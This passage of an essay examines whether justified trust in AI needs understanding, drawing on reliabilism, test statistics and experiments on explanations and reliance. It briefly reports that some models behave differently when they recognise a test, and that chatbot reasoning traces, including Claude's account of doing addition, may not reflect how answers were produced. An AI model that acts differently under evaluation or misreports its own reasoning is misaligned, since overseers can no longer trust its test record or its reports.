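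If a large language model had scored Maria's application, specialists might be able to trace part of its calculation, but nobody could promise her a full account. The bank could still look for a reason in Vaassen's sense without looking inside the model. It could change one fact in her application at a time, run the model again and see what made a difference. This works well for a form with twenty boxes, but less well for a long conversation with a chatbot, where there are far more things to change.

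### Why an honest explanation can fail

Whatever specialists find out, somebody has to explain it to everyone else. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even between people who are honest, keen to succeed and able to communicate perfectly. They describe a person's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already has and show how it leads to the new one. The explainer can't see the listener's network, so she has to try one concept after another.

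In the simplest version of the model, every concept the explainer has is linked to every other. If she has *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is *N* / (*K* + 1). An expert with 300 concepts who shares only one of them with her listener will need 150 attempts on average. If they share nine, she will need 30, and if they share 29, she will need ten. The formula implies that an expert who knows more will need more attempts, unless she also shares more concepts with her listener.

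Each attempt to explain takes time, and each failure is a reason to think that the explainer and listener have less common ground than she had hoped. Suppose she starts out thinking that every amount of common ground, from none to total, is equally likely. Her first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. If it fails, the chance for the next one drops to about one in three. At some point another attempt is no longer worth the time, and both sides can reasonably give up even though a shared concept exists. An explainer who starts out confident that there is common ground will persist longer.

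Truong and colleagues apply this to a refused loan. An expert might talk to the applicant about feature importance scores and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) without helping the applicant understand. A comparison with ordinary credit decisions, which the applicant knows about, might have worked, but the expert doesn't think of it in a short meeting. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always need trust to use complex AI systems, because better explanation techniques won't necessarily remove the problem.

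The argument is mathematical rather than experimental, and it depends on what the model leaves out. Truong and colleagues say that their simplest version is the most favourable case, since real knowledge has fewer links. But their explainer picks concepts blindly, whereas a good teacher starts by asking what the student already knows. Maria could also interrupt the expert to ask whether her missed payments were the problem. Either question would shorten the search considerably.

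In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that the explainer has the right explanation and only needs to get it across. Truong and colleagues suggest that machines come close to this ideal because they can put tacit knowledge into words. Claude's account of how it does addition is a counterexample, since Claude described its own method incorrectly. The word "inevitable" needs a qualification, which Truong and colleagues supply. People who can't get an explanation may reject the output, so they need trust only if they want to use it.

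### Thinking that one understands

People can also believe that an explanation has succeeded when it hasn't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because the attempt had shown them how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was stronger for devices than for film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits.

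They weren't studying AI, but people seem likely to make the same mistake about it. "It predicts the next word" is true of how developers pre-train a language model, and it is short enough to feel like a complete explanation. Someone who has learned it may think she understands why a chatbot gave her a particular answer, when she knows only an outline that applies to every chatbot. Chatbots may strengthen the illusion because they produce fluent explanations on request. Truong and colleagues worry that people who accept superficial explanations now will ask for fewer explanations later.

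For this reason, a person's rating of how well she understands AI is weak evidence that she does. Maria may find the bank's letter clear, but asking her whether her neighbour would get the loan would be a better test of how much she has learned from it.

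## Whether justified trust needs understanding

Maria doesn't know how her bank's software works, and an expert might well fail to explain it to her. If only understanding can give people good grounds for trust, as the argument from understanding claims, she has no good grounds to trust the software. The obvious alternative to understanding is a record of good results. If the software has scored a hundred thousand applicants and accurately predicted which of them would repay, that seems a good reason to rely on its next score, regardless of how it works.

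### What a good record leaves out

People who know that a system has worked, but not why, may be unable to tell when it will stop working. This is probably the best reason to think that justified trust needs understanding. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses a program that told huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. It would have stayed accurate as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. Anyone who knew that it relied on snow could have predicted that it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

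The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch for a similar reason. Some of its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program allowed. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the problem, but an engineer could have found it by comparing the code with the new flight path. Machine learning systems lack readable rules that engineers could check in this way.

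A record can also be accurate and still mislead the people who use it. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The statistics were right, but only because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care. Sending them home because of their low scores would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

People also want to understand a system so they can judge whether it is fair and object when it is wrong. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a patient named Kathryn as a probable drug abuser. It had counted her pets' prescriptions, which were in her name. A good record with other patients did not help her, because she needed to know which prescriptions had produced the score.

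Kathryn's case is a strong argument for giving people reasons, but a weaker one for the claim that trust needs understanding, because a single fact about her score would have been enough for her to challenge it. An auditor can also sometimes detect unfairness without knowing how the software works, for example by counting a lender's mistakes separately for men and women. The snow and rocket examples are harder to answer, because in both the record was good and the next case was different.

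### Reliabilism about computers

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who set out the view in 1979, compares a reliable process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is more likely to be followed by another than a good cup from an unreliable one, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

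Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations. On their account, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can check every step of a large simulation. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing any of these results. Mathematicians can't check every whole number either, but methods such as induction let them prove things about all the numbers at once. Durán and Formanek think that researchers likewise need methods for showing that a simulation is reliable without following it step by step.

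*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the view to medicine and gives another argument for not requiring the steps. Suppose a hospital has a program that makes diagnoses and adds a second one to explain them, perhaps by highlighting part of a scan. The doctors now need a reason to believe that the highlighted part produced the diagnosis. If the second program is opaque too, they can't get this reason by looking inside it, and a third program would raise the same question.

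This is a good argument against treating explanations as a substitute for testing. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because researchers can test them too, as Lindsey and colleagues did by swapping features inside Claude. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as further evidence of reliability. In one sentence they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their view doesn't require it.

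In Goldman's simple version, a person's belief can be justified even if she has no idea that the process behind it is reliable. Maria would be justified in believing the bank's scores as long as the software was reliable, even if nobody had ever tested it. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who calls a method reliable to be able to give reasons, and these must come from sources that are themselves reliable. The reliability of a simulation that needs random numbers, for example, depends on the reliability of the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Most of the public would have to rely on other people for these reasons, since few of us will ever look at test results ourselves.

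### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. The first, verification and validation, carries the most weight. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics, and validation checks that its results match real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they all give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. The third is the record of how similar methods have succeeded or failed in the past. The fourth is expert opinion, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

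In his 2026 chapter, Durán adds that technical performance is never enough. His main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. On a standard measure of how well a system separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.954. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. They announced a law of "normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

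Durán thinks nobody should believe Wu and Zhang's network when it labels someone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and they built no knowledge of either into the network. So besides performance, he looks for evidence that a system draws on what scientists know about its subject and that its results survive debate among experts on that subject.

I think he is right about the network, though the example also gives the other side some support. We can reject the network without knowing what its weights do, but we do need to know something about crime. Under reliabilism, we don't need to follow the calculation, but somebody still needs to understand what the system is supposed to measure.

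A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the judgement of local doctors. Durán therefore defines reliability as how a system *would* perform over an appropriate range of cases, rather than the share of past cases it got right. This definition is better, but it makes reliability harder to establish, because a track record contains only past cases.

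### Medicines, sick babies and dogs

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In a 2019 article on opaque algorithms in medicine, the philosopher Alex London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. London concluded that where our knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is right.

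Aspirin is a better comparison for AI than the MRI scanner, Durán and Jongsma's example of a machine that doctors use responsibly without fully understanding it. Physicists do understand MRI scanners, so doctors can rely on experts' understanding, as airline passengers do. When aspirin was first used, no expert could explain how it worked, but people still seem to have had good grounds for taking it.

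The comparison between aspirin and machine learning has limits. An aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, and human bodies are alike enough that a trial on some people is good evidence about others. Doctors also understand enough about bodies to be more cautious with patients who are less like those in the trial, such as children or pregnant women. We know much less about which differences between hospitals would cause a machine learning system to make mistakes.

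Durán and Jongsma add that justified belief in a result doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can believe the system and say they are putting safety first. So a patient who trusts the doctor's decision is trusting more than the software's accuracy.

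More recently, Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) defends trusting opaque systems in military ethics. It uses work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is capable, reliable, ethical or sincere. Wood imagines an opaque weapons system that works as intended in a great many different tests. People could reasonably call it capable and reliable. If it also held back whenever the target was unclear or civilians were likely to die, he thinks they could call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine. He concludes that "trust does not demand transparency, and arguably never has".

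Wood compares people who work with such systems to dog handlers. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. The comparison plausibly explains where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that the owner's trust is justified. Wood notes that owners aren't always as good as psychologists at predicting their dogs' behavior. His case for justified trust rests on the tests, but these are a poor guide on a battlefield, where the enemy has every reason to create conditions the testers never thought of.

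### How much a clean record can prove

Simple statistics show how much we can learn from testing. Suppose a hospital tests a system for calculating drug doses on *n* patients and it makes no mistakes. Let *p* be its true failure rate. If the trials are independent, so that a failure on one patient doesn't change the chance of a failure on another, the chance of one clean trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

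The hospital wants to know how high *p* could be without making such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians take "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 5%, which gives the equation

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

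After 3,000 trials without a failure, the hospital can claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. To claim a rate under one in a million, it would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten patients a day, that would take more than 800 years, though a thousand such hospitals could do it in about ten months by pooling their records.

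The hospital may know much less about a smaller group of patients than the figure for the whole group suggests. If only 30 of the 3,000 patients had kidney disease, the bound for patients like them is 3/30, or 1 in 10. The system could get the dose wrong for one kidney patient in twelve and still plausibly have a spotless record. A record provides the weakest evidence about small groups, which often have the most reason to worry about fairness.

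The bound also applies only to new cases that resemble the trials. Suppose all 3,000 trial patients were adults, but one in fifty of the hospital's new patients is a child. If the system gets every child's dose wrong, its failure rate is 2%, or twenty times the bound.

Doctors would probably anticipate this problem, because they know that children need different doses. With the husky program, hardly anyone would have thought to check whether the new pictures had as much snow as the old ones. Nobody can compare new cases with old ones in every respect, so testers have to know which respects matter. They can't get this knowledge from a record of successes, and it is the most useful thing that understanding adds.

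As with the chatbot that gave advice about medicines, somebody also has to notice the failures, and strictly speaking, an update to the model starts a new record. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so their clean record in tests may be no evidence of how they behave in real use.

### Rare but serious errors

The 3/*n* calculation counts every failure equally. Humphreys objected to reliabilism on these grounds in a 2020 talk. He argued that an error can be too rare to affect the statistics and yet so serious that we should stop calling the system reliable. Durán reports and answers this objection.

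A police face-matching program might identify 2,999 suspects correctly and then name an innocent person. That one failure raises the 95% upper bound on its error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The program is still very good by this measure, but a defendant could reasonably feel that something important has changed.

If an error would do serious harm, people have a reason to demand a lower failure rate before they rely on the program, and reliabilists can accept that. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the stakes. They borrow an example from the theory of knowledge. A man sees long queues at his bank on a Friday and goes home, because he remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would only mean a small fine, we may be happy to say that he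 knows it will be open. If it would be a disaster, we'd expect him to check the opening hours first. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what he knows, but when they are high he should clearly check before he acts. In the same way, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable for a program that recommends films but not for one that sends people to prison.

An error can also be serious because of what people learn from it. A weather forecaster who is wrong by two degrees has made an ordinary mistake, but one who predicts snow for Cairo in July has probably misunderstood something, and I'd be less inclined to believe her other forecasts. Humphreys seems to have meant this when he said that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent knows what it is talking about. This is the harder objection for reliabilists to answer. If a program labelled even one picture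 of a husky on a ski slope "wolf", an alert researcher would wonder whether it had been recognising wolves at all.

Durán calls the challenge compelling, and his reply depends on what caused the error. If it was a random glitch, the program may be as reliable as before. He suggests checking this by running the program again in similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This is sensible advice, but probably few errors in machine learning will turn out to be random. A neural network normally gives the same output for the same input unless its developers add randomness, so most of its mistakes will recur.

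When errors are systematic, Durán recommends finding out what was wrong with the original evidence of reliability. A face-matching program that worked well before the COVID-19 pandemic might fail when people start wearing masks. He says we should suspend our trust rather than give it up, and resume it when the masks come off or the developers adapt the program. If the evidence was of the wrong kind, as with Wu and Zhang's network, we should replace it with better evidence. If nobody thought to look for the relevant evidence, as with NarxCare and the pets, he relies on experts to question suspicious results, for instance by checking a patient's medical history before calling her a drug abuser.

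Durán admits that these rules won't deal with every case, but he asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty, which no theory of justification can offer. He adds that a serious error may affect only some people. For example, an AI system called BenevolentAI helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, and the drug worked. Doctors later worried that it could leave patients with weak immune systems open to other infections. Durán sees no reason to stop trusting the system's suggestion for other patients.

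These replies show that a reliabilist can take serious errors into account, but they work best when people know what a system responds to. Engineers can predict that masks will cause trouble for a program that measures the distances between eyes, nose and mouth. If a network has learned its own features, they may find out what it depends on only after it has misidentified an innocent person.

### How much understanding is still necessary

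Schmidt and Blatt reach a similar conclusion by looking at the people who use these systems. They work with a project developing a robot to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot's camera may display the label "door, 100%". A newcomer could easily conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The same software can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

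The robot also draws a map of radiation. At present the software is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so the map could mislead a police officer in a contaminated laboratory. The officer needs to know about this limitation, but not how the software draws the map. Schmidt and Blatt also want independent assessors to see a description of the system's main parts, how they fit together and what problems its developers expect. Without some of this knowledge, they argue, the assessors can't foresee what sort of mistakes the system might make. They support reliabilism with these changes but deny that it can avoid the question of transparency altogether.

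Trust in a system can be justified even if nobody can follow the steps inside it. People had good reason to trust aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. It is much more plausible that justified trust requires somebody to know what the system's good results depend on, at least well enough to recognise when those conditions have changed. A program that reads the same printed form every day requires little of this knowledge, whereas a chatbot that will talk to anyone about anything requires a great deal.

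### Opaque people

People are opaque too, as Stephen Downes points out in *Why humans can't trust humans*, his parody of Bailey's essay. One reprint of Bailey's essay opens with a possible answer, that people can trust each other because they understand how the human mind works. But people may understand each other less well than they suppose. Wood similarly says that we trust people in every sense of the word, and that this has nothing to do with having a clear view into their minds.

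John Zerilli and colleagues turned this comparison into an argument about policy in 2019. They worried that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. When a judge explains a sentence, we expect ordinary reasons, about what she believed and what she was trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of algorithms' decisions should generally be at this level too. Durán and Jongsma cite them in arguing that doctors can be responsible for using systems whose workings they don't fully know.

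Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard in a 2022 reply. They argued that in some kinds of situation we should demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they applied this to automated transport. One practical reason for such a demand is that researchers can test a model by changing one fact at a time, which they can't do with a loan officer, and it isn't unfair to ask more of something we can examine more thoroughly. Another is that a widely used model repeats its mistakes everywhere, so a fault that would affect one bad driver's journeys could affect a whole fleet of cars.

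The comparison with people shows that we can have good grounds for trusting something without seeing how it works inside. Anyone who denies this about AI has to explain why surgeons are different. But we may still lack such grounds for trusting AI, because the evidence we use to judge people may not be available for machines.

A driving test takes less than an hour, and by the 3/*n* rule a few dozen correctly handled junctions prove almost nothing about how someone will drive over the next fifty years. We accept the test because we already know a lot about people from experience. Someone who can stop for a red light in the rain can almost certainly recognise one in the sun, and she will try to avoid a child even if there was no child in the test. An examiner testing a self-driving car would not be justified in assuming that its abilities went together like this, so she would need far more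 trials or some knowledge of how the car worked.

We also have ways of living with opaque people that don't depend on predicting them. Bailey describes the American government's policy of having a human approve an AI system's decisions or be able to interrupt them. Downes jokingly describes a version in which one human checks another, which he says is also known as "checks and balances". This is roughly how societies deal with officials whose minds they can't read. Citizens can appeal against a tax bill, for example, without knowing how the official's brain works. Similar checks could make it more reasonable to rely on an opaque AI system, provided that the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the system. A second copy of the same model would probably miss whatever the first one missed, so it would be a poorer check than a second doctor, who may well notice a colleague's mistake.

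## What explanations do to people's trust in experiments

Researchers have often tested whether people trust an AI system more when they get an explanation of it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a weak positive correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

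Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, which here is about 4%. The other 96% of the variation in trust must come from other sources, such as people's past experience or how well the system performs. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people whose system was more explainable than average would trust it more than average, compared with 44 of every 100 people whose system was less explainable than average.

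Atf and Lewis searched three academic databases for computer science papers that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". They found 1,305 records and kept the 90 that met their statistical standards. The search could have missed papers that used another word, such as "interpretability", and it didn't focus on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. If their estimate of how much the results vary is right, the true correlation between explainability and trust in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

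A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already trust a system may be more inclined to find its explanations clear. Many researchers nevertheless assume that explanations increase trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in AI and found that 108 connected it with transparency or explainability, often without testing the connection. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations don't consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it.

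Lower trust can be a good result of an explanation. Anyone who learns that a program recognises wolves by the snow in the background should trust it less. A useful explanation would help people follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and a questionnaire about trust can't distinguish it from deserved trust.

### Feeling that one understands

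Patients are often reluctant to use medical AI, even though it often outperforms doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge investigated why in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, which reports five experiments with 2,699 people. The participants saw algorithms as black boxes, but they also overestimated how well they understood the way human doctors make decisions. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had likewise overestimated how well they understood zips and toilets.

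Cadario (2020), a poster on an early version of this work, reports the results of an intervention designed to make people feel that they understood the algorithm. With the intervention, people's ratings of their understanding rose from 4.20 to 5.71 out of 7 for the algorithm and from 5.31 to 5.79 for the human doctor. Willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31, almost the same as for the doctor. *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021), Nature Human Behaviour's summary of the published paper, describes such interventions as brief.

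This is good evidence that people are more willing to use AI when they feel they understand it. It is much weaker evidence that they need to understand it, since they were willing to use doctors whom they only thought they understood. A similar intervention would presumably make people more willing to use a bad algorithm. Baltes and colleagues note that people sometimes trust a system simply because they have the illusion of an explanation.

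People's trust can also depend more on who made a tool than on an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped researchers design a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated the figures, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

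### The apartment with three bathrooms

These people arguably never got a proper look at how a system works, but some participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see how the model arrived at the predictions, such as by adding $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight.

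For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see how the two-fact model worked guessed its predictions most accurately, so by this test they understood it. People who could see how the eight-fact model worked guessed least accurately, so transparency didn't always produce understanding.

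Participants who understood a model that used two facts about each apartment followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of a black-box model that used eight. They should have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, because its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model set its price too high because it added so much for each bathroom. People who could see the model's workings had the information they needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with the black box did. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people, and got the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made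 the best estimates, and people who could see the model's workings made the worst.

This is a problem for the idea that trust is safer when somebody knows what a system's good results depend on. The participants had that knowledge on the screen but didn't use it, seemingly because they had too much to look at. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who could see its workings became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from transparency essentially disappeared.

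In the third experiment the researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is her final estimate, the "weight of advice" is

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the distance, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Participants' weight of advice was much the same whether they saw the workings of the model that used two facts or were given the black-box model that used eight.

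People's reported confidence differed slightly from their behavior. In the first experiment, people who could see the workings of the two-fact model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-fact black box. The second experiment showed no significant difference. A researcher who had run only the first experiment and used only a questionnaire might have reported that transparency raises trust.

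### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a flaw in several earlier experiments that seemed to show people decide better when an AI system explains its advice. The AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people follow the AI's advice more often will improve their scores, even if they have understood nothing.

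Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The study recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each version of each task. Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the answer. For the logic questions, a person wrote the explanations.

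On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

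The researchers also tried showing participants the case for the second most likely answer, alongside the first, when the AI's confidence was low. Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less often, but they didn't get significantly more answers right, because when they doubted the AI they still had to find the right answer themselves. Replacing the software's highlighting with an expert's didn't significantly help either.

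The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw the simplest explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, people may have become more careful because they had seen some of the AI's track record, including its failures, rather than because its explanations were good.

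### When an explanation makes checking easier

People who accept a bad explanation may have decided that it isn't worth checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If a program answers a reading comprehension question and explains its answer, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people will just accept the answer. On this view, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations hardly reduced the effort of checking.

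Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong answers. They ran five studies, each with between 76 and 340 people, who had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who got an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who got only the answer, but on harder mazes they did so less often. Explanations helped more when they were easier to understand, and people also followed wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher cash value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for hard mazes.

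This is the best evidence here that explanations can improve people's reliance on AI, and it gives a plausible reason for the earlier failures. But a maze is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a route runs into a wall. An explanation of a bank's decision on Maria's loan can't show her or the loan officer whether she would have repaid it. At most, it can help them check whether the software had her payments right and whether its reasons make sense. The results are therefore more encouraging for tasks such as checking a calculation than for predictions about people.

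Designers can also make people think harder, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures like this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more good advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by users' trust ratings would have picked a less effective one.

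### Chatbots that show their reasoning

These experiments used much simpler systems than today's chatbots, which often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Atf and Lewis cite work by Miles Turpin suggesting that this reasoning may not reflect the real reasons for the answer. Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition is a small example.

If an explanation is useful because it makes checking easier, though, it doesn't have to describe what happened inside the model. A reader can confirm that 36 and 59 make 95 by carrying the one, or check a mathematical proof or a piece of code, without knowing how the model found the answer. The man who asked a chatbot about his two medicines can't check a paragraph of pharmacology, so a fluent explanation might only make him more likely to accept the answer, as the highlighting did with the beer reviews.

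Most people will probably skip a chatbot's reasoning if reading it takes longer than solving the problem. These predictions come from experiments with other systems and could be wrong. For example, a person using a chatbot can question a step she doubts, which nobody could do with the apartment model.

Research on chatbots and coding assistants also needs a valid measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise software researchers, including some at companies that sell AI assistants, for equating trust with how often programmers accept the code an assistant suggests. Programmers may accept code because they are short of time, and many use these tools while doubting their accuracy. Under this measure, accepting bad code also counts as a success.

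### When an explanation costs accuracy

Simple models are usually easier to explain than complex ones, but they are sometimes less accurate. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people which they would want if they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy. Their seven studies had 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

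The participants first rated how important it was for people to be able to understand an AI system's decisions, even if the system was accurate. In representative samples from the two countries, the average rating was about 3.7 on a five-point scale. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the system allocated something scarce. Participants in an earlier sample considered explanations most important for uses such as parole decisions and least important for organising photographs.

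Nussberger and colleagues then gave other participants a slider that ran from a completely accurate system that nobody could explain to a completely explainable system that was not at all accurate. On average, people favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, which was also when people had most wanted explanations. The preference was modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers. It may also have been inflated, because the researchers had defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which few people would oppose.

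People can move a slider in seconds, so these answers may not be their considered views. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries that spent five days on the question. The organisers chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry to resemble the population of England. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, discussed four situations in which an organisation might use AI, and voted on which of three systems it should choose.

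| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 votes | 5 votes | 31 votes |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 vote | 2 votes | 33 votes |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 votes | 20 votes | 9 votes |
| Criminal justice | 15 votes | 13 votes | 8 votes |

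In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of the jurors chose the most accurate system, even though it gave no explanation. They reasoned that accuracy saves lives and that stroke patients rarely ask how their doctors reached a diagnosis. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in.

Only 25% of jurors chose the most accurate system for recruitment, and 22% did for criminal justice. Jurors thought that rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time, just as Maria could use the bank's letter. They also doubted that any job had a single best candidate. In the criminal justice case, some doubted that software could judge whether a person would reoffend, and they worried about bias in the data. Bias is a sensible reason to care less about accuracy, because if the records that developers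 use to score a system are biased, a high score may mean only that the system has copied the bias.

Nussberger and colleagues found that people favour accuracy over explanation more when the stakes are high, which seems to conflict with the criminal justice vote. But their participants chose between the two for vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats, not criminal justice. The jurors' votes suggest that what the explanation is for matters as well as the stakes. A patient mostly wants the right treatment, while a defendant may also want an explanation to help contest the decision.

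Thirty-six jurors are too few to show what the public wants, and the choice of witnesses may explain some of the difference between the situations. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, but not from anyone the systems would judge. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to give the jurors clear choices, not to match real systems. The two juries disagreed about recruitment, with Coventry giving 14 of its 18 votes to the middle option and Manchester splitting evenly among the three.

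Doctors may want explanations more than patients do. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, though they didn't have to give up any accuracy to get it. Doctors have to answer for their decisions, while patients can leave the explaining to their doctors. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers shouldn't give people the same right to an explanation in every field.

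### Felt trust and justified trust

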